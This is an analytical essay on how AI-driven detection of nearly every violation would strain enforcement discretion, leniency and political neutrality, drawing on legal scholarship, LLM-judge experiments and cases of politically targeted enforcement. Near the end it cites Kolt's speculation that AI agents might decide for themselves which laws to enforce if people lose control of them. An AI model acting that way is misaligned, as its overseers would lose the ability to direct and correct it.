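Even an agency that correctly identifies every violation has to decide what to do about each one. It might know who left interest off a tax return, who told the benefits office late about a new job, and which café put a table outside its permitted area. Enforcement discretion is an official's or agency's legal freedom to decide whether and how to act on a violation. So far, agencies have mostly used it on the few violations they noticed. If AI agents show them nearly all violations, they will have to decide about millions of cases in which nothing used to happen because nobody knew about them.

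### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Speed limits seem easy to automate because a car is either over the limit or it isn't. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They took speed readings from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer during an hour-long commute and gave them, along with data on the speed limits, to 52 programmers. Each programmer independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

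The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the work, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another had to follow the law's intent, which could mean tolerating minor infractions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a spoken briefing on its requirements.

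The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that some students' programs issued no tickets, while others working from the same data issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would.

Much of the difference arises because the speed limit does not define what counts as one offence. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays 2 mph over the limit for ten minutes. That could be one violation or 600. If she drops below the limit for a moment halfway through, it could also be two. Legislators never had to settle this, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket.

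Benefit and tax rules have the same gap. A claimant who forgets for a year to report a lodger has made one omission, or twelve if each monthly payment counts separately. With a penalty of £50 for each omission, she owes £50 or £600.

The recorded drive also showed that a driver can break the limit while trying to obey it, since on hilly roads the car went too fast even with cruise control set exactly to the limit. When asked afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all the students said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

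A better statute could have defined an offence, but in this experiment the students who wrote the code had to choose the definition, and they were not lawyers. Hartzog and a colleague, who presented the work, wanted people with rule-making authority to make such choices and the code to be open to inspection.

### How literally language models apply rules

A language model does not need a programmer to define every term in advance, so it might supply some of the judgement that the students' programs lacked. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have tested how models decide when the law and sympathy favor different outcomes.

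In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his support specifically at the crimes. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing his conviction, and in whether he was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. When he was remorseful and precedent favoured upholding the conviction, the model upheld it in all 25 runs. Only 40% of the judges who saw that version did, though just a handful of judges saw each version.

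Posner and Saran then told the model that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. The model often mentioned the officer's later work for reconciliation but treated it as no excuse. The instruction weakened the effect of precedent on the model's decisions without helping sympathetic defendants. Asking for mercy in general terms may therefore only make a model's decisions less predictable.

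Their second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. A woman suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions, the judge had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a flexible standard told the judge to use the law of whichever state had the closest ties to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both friends lived.

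*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that of 61 federal judges, 52% followed the law as the study's designers understood it, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They avoided it 69% of the time, although the law called for that in only 54% of their cases, and they departed further from the law when it gave them a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule.

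Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, because it always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, even when the rule required the law of the place of the accident. So some older models misapplied the rule rather than following it literally. Two of the Llama models avoided the cap much as the judges did.

The gap between judges and models may be smaller than the difference between 52% and 100%. The judges had 50 minutes, and some probably misread the facts. Posner and Saran also doubt that the flexible standard had only one right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate judgement. People will also disagree about whether a judge who refuses to cut an injured woman's compensation by two-thirds has made an error or done justice. Eric Posner points out that law students also follow rules more rigidly than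 judges do, and in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* he asked whether his audience would want law students to be judges.

Following the law strictly is different from reading it literally. Suppose a rule bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in wearing brand-new ones. People judging such cases consider both the rule's wording and its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that earlier studies found models' judgements correlate very highly with people's, though a model's answers vary less from one run to the next than people's do from one another. A capable model can therefore probably recognise when a technical violation did no harm.

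These experiments tested how models interpret the law, which is only part of what a benefits agency needs to know. An official who drops a £20 case usually agrees the claimant broke the rule but decides the case isn't worth pursuing. A model that follows rules faithfully should be able to do the same if the agency's instructions tell it when to drop a case. The danger is that much of today's leniency is unwritten, so an agent that follows its instructions perfectly won't show it.

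### The case for acting on every violation

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail at making law, one of which is to publish rules and then enforce different ones. If the posted limit is 55 mph but officers start writing tickets at 65, drivers have to learn the real limit from experience or rumour. Newcomers and anxious drivers then obey a lower limit than everyone else.

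In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis argued that the worst and most frequent injustice comes from discretion, and that the power to be lenient is also the power to discriminate. An inspector who lets nine builders off with a warning and fines the tenth has acted legally each time. The tenth builder will have trouble showing that anything was wrong. Nobody reviews the nine warnings, since builders who get one don't appeal.

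Speed cameras offer a way to measure how officers use discretion. A camera tickets every driver who passes above its threshold, so its tickets show roughly who speeds at that place and time. *Man vs. Machine* compared camera tickets with officers' tickets in Lafayette, Louisiana, and found that drivers ticketed by officers were significantly more likely to be Black or female than those ticketed by cameras. No single officer's record would have revealed this difference, because every ticketed driver had been speeding.

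Leniency can also harm competitors who obey the rules, and customers. If an official excuses a restaurant from adding a second fire exit, competitors that paid for one are at a disadvantage, and the restaurant's customers are at greater risk in a fire. An official who feels sorry for the owner in front of her may overlook both groups.

Full enforcement might even improve the law. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. Selective enforcement lets a bad rule survive because influential people seldom suffer from it. If the authorities detected every senator who broke the rules on employing a nanny and every newspaper editor who broke the rules on building an extension, legislators would probably review those rules quickly.

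The evidence for this last argument is mixed. Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in Fresno, California, using smart water meters to detect households that watered their gardens at forbidden times. Automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut violations by 17%. Complaints rose about twelvefold, and the city cancelled the automated enforcement. In Arlington, Texas, 59% of voters supported a ban on red-light cameras in 2015, according to Hartzog and colleagues. Universal enforcement clearly creates political pressure, but in these two cities that pressure ended automated enforcement without changing the rules.

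Fuller also would not have approved of the programs that issued a ticket per sensor reading. Another of the eight ways he said lawmaking can fail is by demanding the impossible, as when officials punish a driver for speeding because the car's cruise control can't keep up with the hills. In an earlier debate, he imagined a town that bans vehicles from a park where some local patriots want to mount a wartime truck as a memorial. He thought nobody could say whether the truck broke the rule without asking what the rule was for. The strongest case for full enforcement therefore covers every violation of a rule as a sensible person understands it. It allows mild penalties, but it doesn't allow officials to let people off because they like them or have run out of time.

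### What the written rule leaves out

Legislators often write a rule more broadly than they expect anyone to apply it. In the United States, someone who finds $20 in the street and keeps it has taxable income. Congress taxes income from nearly any source because every exemption tempts people to disguise their wages as something exempt, and it relies on the IRS to ignore the $20. An AI agent with access to everyone's bank deposits would not ignore such sums unless someone had written down that it should.

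Hartzog and colleagues stress that many laws rest on such unstated assumptions of leniency. The strictness can be deliberate. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren suggests the phrase "optimal hypocrisy" for laws that are strict on paper to satisfy activists but enforced only to a limited extent. His example is a Maryland motorway with a 55 mph limit, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. Davis and Fuller would presumably answer that the legislature should change the limit. That is a good answer for one road, but it is less helpful if agents start to enforce thousands of such rules long before any legislature has reviewed them.

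Other cases call for leniency because nobody could have foreseen them. Plato complained in *The Statesman* that people and their circumstances differ too much for any simple rule to suit everyone. Engineers of self-driving cars have met a small version of this problem. If a stopped car blocks the lane and the road markings forbid crossing the line, nearly every human driver goes round it. Inside Science describes how a car programmed never to break the law might just sit there. Programmers can add an exception for stopped cars, but it would not cover a fallen tree. A language model may cope better because it can recognise that the two obstacles are similar, although it needs permission to act on that. An agency could tell its agents to refer any case to an official if applying the rule would defeat its purpose. This would work as long as the agents referred the right cases and the official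 had time to read them.

#### Forbearance as informal welfare

Some leniency is a policy known as forbearance, a government's deliberate and revocable decision not to enforce a rule against known violators. The political scientist Alisha Holland studied it in Bogotá, Lima and Santiago, mainly through unlicensed street vendors and people who had built homes on land they did not own. In *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017), she argues that it works as informal welfare, as when a city that cannot or will not pay unemployment benefits lets people sell fruit on the pavement.

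Holland collected data on street vendors and enforcement operations by district. In Lima and Santiago, where each district elects its own mayor, poorer districts acted less against vendors, and differences in their resources explained little of this. The mayors knew where the vendors were, and many of their voters depended on the trade. These findings count against the usual explanation for unenforced laws in poor districts, which is that the government is too weak to enforce them.

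Full enforcement would have taken away vendors' livelihoods without replacing them. But forbearance is poor welfare in some respects. It helps people who have something to sell and the nerve to break the law, and may do nothing for someone too ill to stand at a stall. Part of the burden falls on pedestrians and on shopkeepers who pay rent. And because a mayor can end forbearance at any time, a vendor can't safely invest in a better stall.

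Cheap AI agents would make it harder to disguise a policy of leniency toward unlicensed street vendors. A mayor who leaves them alone can now blame a shortage of inspectors. That excuse would disappear if an agent could identify every unlicensed stall from street photographs and draft the notices overnight. The mayor would have to evict the vendors, license them or admit to ignoring the law. Licences would be the best result for most vendors, but the mayor might not dare to propose them if shopkeepers were paying attention.

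#### Lawbreaking before reform

Laws sometimes change because enough people have already broken them. Hartzog and colleagues cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and worry that perfect surveillance and enforcement would make such disobedience impossible. These are awkward examples, because King broke laws openly and argued that one should accept the penalty. Better detection would do little to hinder a protester who wants the police to see him.

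The argument is stronger for ordinary people who break a rule without wanting to be martyrs. In England in the 1980s, many DIY shops and garden centres opened illegally on Sundays. Some councils took them to court and others left them alone. Customers got used to Sunday shopping, no serious harm followed, and in 1994 Parliament legalised most of it. If every shop had received a large fine on the first Sunday, people would have had much less experience to learn from.

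Even so, it matters how the state responds to the violations it sees. A modest fine each Sunday would have made opening more expensive, but determined shops could have continued, and the fines would have left a public record of how many did. When Hartzog presented the speeding experiment at a conference, he said that perfect prevention worried him even more than perfect enforcement. A till that didn't work on Sundays, for example, would have completely ended the shops' experiment with Sunday trading.

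### Whether inefficiency protects mercy or luck

Hartzog and colleagues propose a general principle to prevent these harms, which is that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately preserve or add a similar amount of inefficiency and indeterminacy at another. For instance, an agency that detects violations automatically might require an official to handle every sanction by hand. They see an advantage in leaving the leniency unwritten, because then nobody has to set principles of forgiveness in advance.

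Suppose an agency can see 100,000 violations. In 20,000 of them, a reasonable person who knew all the facts would let the violator off. The agency could sanction everyone, keep so few staff that it sanctions only 10,000 people chosen at random, or have an official read every file. Assume the official recognises three-quarters of the people who deserve leniency and mistakenly lets off 5% of the rest.

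| Policy | Sanctioned despite deserving leniency | Others sanctioned | Share of sanctions that are too harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction everyone | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| Sanction 10,000 at random | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Official reads every file | 5,000 | 76,000 | 6% |

The staff shortage protects 18,000 people who deserve leniency, which is more than the official protects. But it protects them only because it protects nearly everyone, including 72,000 people with no good excuse. It does not change how likely a sanction is to be too harsh. The 18,000 escape by luck, and a mother who missed a deadline because her child was in hospital gets no help from the shortage if hers is one of the 10,000 files.

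Real agencies would do worse than choose at random, because an office with too few staff will tend to pursue cases that are easy to prove against people who won't fight back. The IRS's mail audits of low-paid workers are an example. The people who escape are then those with complicated affairs and good accountants, and there is no obvious reason to give them priority for leniency.

The principle also doesn't specify how much inefficiency is enough. If agents multiply the number of detected violations by 300, it is unclear whether the agency should sanction the same number of people as before or twice as many. Hartzog and colleagues say the preserved inefficiency should be proportional, but they give no common unit for measuring how much a slower signature offsets a faster search.

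When they write about inefficiency, though, they usually mean having someone in the process who can understand the context and say no. The official in the third row of the table is such a person. She is valuable because she reads the file well, and she is slow only because that takes time. Giving her a bad computer to keep her slow would satisfy the wording of the principle but gain the agency nothing.

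Slow enforcement has one real use, limiting the damage from a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. If Australia's benefits agency had been able to send only 50 averaged debt notices a week, courts and journalists could have found the fault before it reached hundreds of thousands of people. HMRC limited itself to roughly that pace when it restarted its Child Benefit enquiries. A cap like this makes sense for a new system or a newly enforced rule, and the agency can raise it as evidence comes in. It is a poor permanent substitute for leniency because chance would decide which violators are spared.

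### Leniency in writing

If leniency shouldn't depend on luck, an agency can write down when it will be lenient. With AI agents it has little choice, because any leniency that remains after automation has to be somewhere in the instructions, the software or the model's training. The agency still chooses whether to make it public.

The simplest way to be lenient is to set a tolerance. British police guidance suggests ticketing drivers in a 30 mph zone only from 35 mph, which allows for inaccurate speedometers and hills. Another way is to forgive a first mistake. Under a French law of 2018, someone who breaks an administrative rule for the first time in good faith can generally put it right without a penalty. The person still has to pay any tax due, and the administration has to prove bad faith to impose the penalty.

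Agencies can also write off small sums. Australian law requires the government to waive certain small benefit debts that would cost more to collect than they are worth. AI agents could unintentionally end these waivers by making collection cheaper. A $60 debt that costs $100 to recover would qualify for a waiver, but it would no longer qualify if the cost fell to $5, even though the debtor is as poor as before. A legislature that values these waivers as mercy should waive debts below a fixed amount, regardless of the cost of collection.

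An amnesty gives people a limited time to correct old mistakes at a reduced penalty or none. It suits the period when an agency first becomes able to see every violation, because people formed their habits before it could. If amnesties are repeated, people learn to wait for the next one. A legislature can also lower the penalties set by law, starting with large flat fines for small violations.

Leniency written into the rules can reach far more people than leniency left to an official's discretion. The IRS will generally waive penalties for filing or paying late if the taxpayer has had a clean record for three years. But in 2012, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration estimated that more than a million taxpayers who qualified for this waiver for tax year 2010 had not received it. Most people don't know about it, and those who do are more likely to have an accountant. An agent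 that checks everyone for violations could just as easily check who qualifies for a waiver.

If an agency publishes how much it tolerates, people who want to exploit the tolerance will treat it as the new limit. This is presumably why the IRS redacts its thresholds for mismatched records. An agency can reduce this problem by forgiving only occasional violations, or by publishing the principle and keeping the exact number secret. But secret thresholds come close to the secret law that Fuller objected to, and someone penalised just above the threshold can't check that the agency set it fairly.

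Publishing a policy of leniency also removes useful ambiguity. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1984 that criminal law sometimes depends on what he called acoustic separation, in which the public hears a strict rule and officials hear a softer one. The strict rule deters people, and the softer one prevents injustice to those who break the strict rule for good reasons. Publishing both rules ends the separation. For benefits, publishing the softer rule can also be politically impossible. A minister can quietly allow staff to ignore overpayments of £30, but may be forced out if a headline calls the policy a £30 allowance for cheats.

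The danger to leniency is easy to exaggerate, because an agency can announce leniency as a policy instead of leaving it to individual officials. In 2002 the IRS announced that it would not pursue people for tax on frequent-flyer miles that they earned on business trips and used for personal travel. It cited the technical and administrative difficulties of taxing the miles, and kept the right to change the policy, though not retroactively. Travellers got a clear answer that did not depend on a sympathetic auditor. An AI agent that could value every free flight would remove some of the difficulties the IRS cited. But people have relied on the announcement for more than two decades, and a published promise is harder to withdraw than an informal practice.

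Davis accepted that a published rule cannot include reasons for leniency that nobody anticipated. He wanted to eliminate unnecessary discretion and control the rest by having agencies publish their policies, give reasons and let someone check their decisions. An agency could automatically apply the leniency written into its rules and allow officials to go beyond it if they record why. If officials keep recording the same reason, the agency should add it to the rule.

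### A pay rise reported three weeks late

Imagine a care worker who receives a benefit that falls by 55p for every extra pound she earns. Her pay rises by £12 a week, so her benefit should fall by £6.60. She reports the rise three weeks late, and by then the agency has overpaid her £19.80. The rules allow a £50 penalty for a late report without a good excuse.

Under selective enforcement, probably nothing happens. The office updates her pay and nobody works out the £19.80. If an official does notice, he may let it go, or he may pursue it because he is having a bad day.

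An agent that enforces the rule in full sends her a bill for £69.80. After the cut in her benefit, the rise leaves her £5.40 a week better off, so the bill equals about 13 weeks of that gain. If the software treats each week of silence as a separate failure, it adds three penalties instead of one, and she owes £169.80, or more than seven months of the gain. Across all claimants who make this mistake, the penalties would bring in at least two and a half times as much as the overpayments.

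Suppose the agency writes off overpayments below £25, along with the penalty. The care worker now pays nothing. A colleague who reports the same rise after four weeks was overpaid £26.40 and owes £76.40, so one more week of delay costs her £76.40. An agency can avoid this jump by always recovering the overpayment and making the penalty grow gradually with the amount or the delay.

Forgiving the first mistake works better here. The care worker repays £19.80, perhaps over several weeks, and gets a letter that explains the rule. If she breaks the rule again within a year or two, the penalty applies. Someone who tries to profit from this policy can only once gain the use of £19.80 for a few weeks.

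None of these policies depends on why she was late. She might have been ill, or might not have noticed the rise until she saw her payslip. An official could ask her, and an agent could do so at almost no cost to the agency. But if she needs an hour or two to find a hospital letter, her time is worth about as much as the debt. For small sums, automatic forgiveness is therefore kinder than a sympathetic hearing. A hearing becomes worthwhile when much more is at stake, as it was for Dutch parents who faced a €10,000 bill because they were €100 short.

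The example also raises doubt about whether the reporting rule is needed. If the agent can detect the rise within days, it must have the employer's payroll record, so the agency already has the information it wants to punish her for not reporting. It could use that record to lower her next payment, as Universal Credit already does for most employees. She would then need to report only changes that an employer can't, such as a partner moving in or out, and in those cases an official may well need to hear her explanation.

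## State power and the choice of whom to punish

An agency that can forgive the care worker for reporting her pay rise late can also forgive everyone else and punish her. If she organises a strike that month and then receives a £50 penalty, she can't say that she kept the rule. Selective enforcement has always allowed this, but officials have so far known about few people's violations. If AI agents uncover most violations, officials could have a lawful reason to punish almost anyone they choose.

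### How common violations become power

The argument has four steps:

1. Most people break some rule sooner or later, often without knowing it.
2. Cheap checks will let the state find most of these violations.
3. Officials will remain free to decide which of them to punish.
4. Whoever makes that decision can therefore lawfully punish almost anyone.

The legal scholar William Stuntz made an older version of the argument about criminal law in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001). He argued that American legislators and prosecutors both gain from broad criminal codes. Legislators look tough on crime, and prosecutors can choose among charges, which helps them extract guilty pleas. Nobody expects prosecutors to charge everyone the code covers, so the code is a poor guide to whom the state will punish. Stuntz feared a future in which the law made everyone a felon and left police and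 prosecutors to decide whom to treat as one.

The prosecutors Stuntz describes still need evidence, and a broad criminal code gives them little power over someone whose offences nobody has noticed. AI agents could supply much of that evidence. Stuntz's argument also applies better to administrative rules than to crimes in some ways, because many of these rules don't require proof of intent and the agency can usually impose the sanction without first persuading a jury.

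A long enough search will find that most people have broken some rule. If someone has a probability v of breaking a given rule in a given year, the chance of finding at least one violation in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. If v is 2%, checking ten rules for each of ten years gives an 87% chance of finding at least one violation.

| What the agency checks | Number of checks | Chance of at least one violation |
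|---|---|---|
| One rule for one year | 1 | 2% |
| 20 rules for one year | 20 | 33% |
| 20 rules for seven years | 140 | 94% |

This assumes that every person is equally careful and that one violation doesn't make another more likely. Very careful people would do better than the table suggests, though few people know every rule that applies to them.

The argument is weaker for violations that leave no record, such as cash jobs, and for sanctions set by a formula that leaves officials no choice. A £50 penalty will also silence very few people. The power is greatest where someone can lose a licence or a job over a small violation, or where the investigation is itself a punishment. A restaurant owner who wins a licence dispute after eight months may already have gone out of business.

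Officials may be able to deter opposition without imposing a penalty. A street vendor in Lima who knows that the mayor tolerates her illegal stall has a good reason not to campaign against him.

### Picking the person first

In 1940 the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, warned federal prosecutors against picking a person and then searching the law books for an offence to pin on him. He thought a prosecutor had a fair chance of finding at least a technical violation by almost anyone.

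An agency can search for a violation by applying a rule to many people, or search for a violator by starting with a name and trying one rule after another. The IRS does the first when it looks for returns that omit bank interest, and the person who writes the program doesn't know whose names will come up.

Suppose the freelance web designer who went to Florida also runs a website that embarrasses the governor. An agent with access to her records could reread seven years of tax returns, compare her home-office deduction with the floor plan in an old property listing, check whether she had a permit for her new porch, and look for a benefit she claimed for a week too long. Making 140 such checks would cost about $26,000 if each took an examiner an hour at the IRS's hourly cost for in-person audits, and $140 if an agent made them at $1 each.

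An agency could do this without enforcing its rules against everyone. It could go on examining one person in 300 and still run the search on anyone its director disliked.

The high cost of such a search has never protected very prominent people, because a government that wants to remove a senator or a central banker can easily spend $26,000. The cost does protect less prominent people, who would therefore be affected most if agents made searches cheaper. Searching the records of 50,000 local activists and small donors would cost $1.3 billion with human examiners but $7 million with agents.

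### Political cases before AI agents

For decades, American presidents and officials have faced accusations of choosing targets for political reasons. No public evidence shows that AI selected the targets in any of the cases below.

#### Nixon and the IRS

On a White House tape from May 1971, President Richard Nixon said he wanted an IRS commissioner who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends". He appointed Johnnie Walters. In September 1972 Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of several hundred staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. Congressional staff later found no evidence that the IRS had audited people because of the list.

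The IRS did not always resist political pressure. Between 1969 and 1973 its Special Services Staff compiled files on about 11,000 people and organisations, many of them politically active. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee included misuse of the IRS in an article of impeachment against President Nixon, who resigned before the full House could vote. In 1976 Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns.

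Nixon's aides had plenty of names and possible tax violations, but they lacked direct access to the files, so they had to ask someone who could refuse.

#### The 2013 dispute over political groups

Under President Barack Obama, a dispute broke out over a shortcut IRS staff used to choose which applications for tax-exempt status to examine closely. They had to examine some because certain groups that apply may campaign in elections only if that is not their main activity. In May 2013, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that staff had picked out groups with names containing terms such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots", which are common among conservative groups. Staff had also asked some groups unnecessary questions, for example about their donors. Of 296 applications that TIGTA reviewed, the IRS had denied none by December 2012, but 160 were still waiting, some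 after more than three years.

The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation of the IRS in 2015 without charges, having found mismanagement but no evidence of political motives. In 2017 the IRS apologised to conservative groups as part of a settlement, and the government agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle another case. That year the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that IRS staff had also used terms associated with the left, such as "Progressive" and "Occupy", to select applications for review.

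The groups had submitted all the information themselves, so the dispute was only about the agency's discretion. The dispute shows that selection can follow political lines without an enemies list. It also shows that a delay can hurt a group even if the agency never rules against it, since tax status granted a year after an election comes too late to help the group in that election.

#### The mortgage referrals of 2025 and 2026

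Bill Pulte directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and chairs the two mortgage companies it oversees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Inman's *GAO Will Look Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie* (2025) reports that he referred New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Eric Swalwell, and Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. All four deny wrongdoing. Eight Senate Democrats complained in their *Letter to GAO re FHFA Mortgage Fraud Investigations* (2025) that Pulte seemed to have publicly accused only prominent Democrats and public officials. Pulte has repeatedly called his investigations nonpartisan.

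These were criminal referrals, but a regulator made them, and the government's main sanction against Cook has been trying to remove her from her job. In the official transcript of the Supreme Court argument, the government's lawyer alleges deceit or gross negligence in mortgage applications that she submitted within two weeks of each other in 2021, for homes in Michigan and Georgia. He alleges that she called both homes her primary residence, which can get a borrower better terms. In *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook to August 5, 2026, Notice*, her lawyer, Abbe Lowell (2026), denies any intentional wrongdoing and disputes that she benefited from the classification.

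President Donald Trump announced Cook's removal in August 2025, ten days after the referral. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while the case continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, but did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify removing her. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reported no sign at that time of a criminal investigation of Cook moving forward.

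The White House then made a new attempt to remove her, with a committee of three senior officials to consider whether there is cause to fire her. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has refused to appear before the committee because her lawyer believes the outcome is predetermined. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December.

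During the Supreme Court argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whom Trump appointed, warned that allowing a president to fire a governor without any review would encourage presidents to "search and destroy and find something", perhaps an old and trivial allegation that is hard to disprove. The Federalist (2026) also quotes his prediction that "once these tools are unleashed, they are used by both sides".

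James is the only one of the four whom a grand jury is known to have indicted. The October 2025 indictment alleged that she misdescribed a house in Virginia, which would save her about $19,000 over the life of the loan. A month later a federal judge dismissed it because the government had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan. The ruling set aside everything that followed from the "defective appointment" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Prosecutors then failed twice to persuade other grand juries to approve the charges (Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments*). At the hearing on the government's appeal, two of the three judges appeared to agree that the appointment was improper (Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). None of these proceedings decided whether James committed fraud.

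The referrals also raised questions about data access. Pulte said he had received a "tip". But according to The Real Deal (2025), Fannie Mae employees complained that senior officials had improperly asked staff to open particular mortgage files, and the company's investigators looked into the complaints. Fannie Mae announced an AI fraud-detection unit with the software company Palantir in May 2025, but no published evidence connects it to the referrals. A few employees with access to the files would have been enough to check a handful of well-known people.

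It is harder to establish how selective the referrals were. ProPublica reported in September 2025 that at least three members of Trump's cabinet had also called more than one home a primary residence in mortgage papers. The White House said they had followed the law. A borrower can honestly make two such statements, for instance after moving. Pulte may also have searched more widely than his referrals suggest. Raw Story's *Trump's intel pick targeted Todd Blanche with mortgage-fraud microscope* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had looked into the mortgages of Todd Blanche, now Trump's attorney general. If the report is right, loyalty to the president does not protect people from a search, though it may affect what happens afterwards.

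### Officials who refuse, leak or stall

Walters could stop Dean's list because Dean needed him. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes this point more generally. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. Anthropic wants its models to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a person might.

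When an improper investigation involves fewer people, it is less likely that someone will refuse to take part or tell a journalist. Suppose it needs 30 employees and each independently has a 5% chance of doing either. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If agents do most of the work and only three people take part, the chance falls to 14%.

Real employees don't decide independently. A manager can pick the loyal ones, and most people look at what their colleagues are doing. But one very stubborn person in the right job can matter more than 30 ordinary ones.

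Keeping a human reviewer would not necessarily preserve the check. The official who approves the web designer's tax bill would see an accurate file about a real mistake in the designer's home-office deduction, but might never learn that the search began with the designer's name. The employees at Fannie Mae could complain because somebody had asked them to open particular people's files, and an agency would be most likely to hand that step to an agent.

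Staff resistance has failed often enough that nobody should rely on it alone. James's lawyer says that career prosecutors refused to bring her case and that Trump then put an ally in charge (Bloomberg Government's *James Comey, Letitia James Charges Dismissed by US Judge*). The refusal delayed the indictment but didn't prevent it. In April 2025 the IRS's acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned after the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE, but the IRS still handed over thousands that summer. Staff can also obstruct a proper order, such as a newly elected minister's instruction to audit companies that the office has always left alone.

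Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI enforcement could give "unprecedented legal power" to whoever controls the agents, including AI companies and authoritarian governments. A company could direct its agents to enforce some laws and neglect others to suit its business. This would be most tempting for a supplier whose software helps a tax office examine large companies, since the supplier is probably one of them. Kolt also expects that agents may in time decide for themselves which laws to enforce and against whom, perhaps unpredictably if people lose control of them.

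### Putting the records together

The search of the web designer's life requires having her tax returns, property records, building permits and benefit claims in one place. Different agencies usually hold these, often under different laws. This separation inconveniences honest officials, but it also forces a dishonest one to ask several people for help and give each of them a reason.

On 20 March 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directs US agencies, as far as the law allows, to give officials chosen by the president or agency heads full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also directs agencies to remove internal rules that hinder sharing, and to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

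There is a good case for some of this sharing. A benefits office without access to death certificates will keep paying people who have died, and several of the errors described earlier happened because nobody checked a second record. The order makes sharing the default within the government, though it does not create a single national database or repeal the laws on tax and privacy. Agencies could get most of the benefit by answering each other's narrow questions, such as whether a person is alive, without handing over the whole file.

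Venezuela is an example of a government combining records to identify its opponents. In 2003 and 2004, millions of Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote on whether to remove President Hugo Chávez. A legislator allied with Chávez published the signers' names online. Government supporters later distributed a program called Maisanta, which combined the list with the electoral register. It showed whether each of some 12 million voters had signed and whether they took part in certain social programmes.

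In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues matched the list to household surveys. After the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. People also reported that officials had refused them passports, public jobs and contracts. Thousands of ordinary officials must have looked up names or known of colleagues who did, so the people who were supposed to restrain the government helped it punish its opponents.

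The Maisanta program held only a few facts about each voter. An official could use it to deny someone a job, but would have needed another pretext to fine her. An official with combined records and an AI agent to search them could find that pretext.

### When stronger enforcement limits arbitrary power

Universal enforcement could also protect people from a vindictive government, because an official gains little by singling out one violator if the agency punishes most of them anyway. When an agency normally punishes one violator in 300, being singled out makes a person about 300 times as likely to be punished. If the agency already punishes 90% of violators, her risk rises only from 90% to nearly 100%.

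This protection depends on punishing nearly every violator, not just finding them. An agency that screens the whole population and then punishes one known violator in 300 is more dangerous than today's agencies, because it has a ready file on the other 299. This could last for years, since screening is cheap and the public may not tolerate so many penalties. Even when the agency punishes 90% of violators, officials can still help their friends by putting them in the other 10%, a favour Nixon wanted for his own friends.

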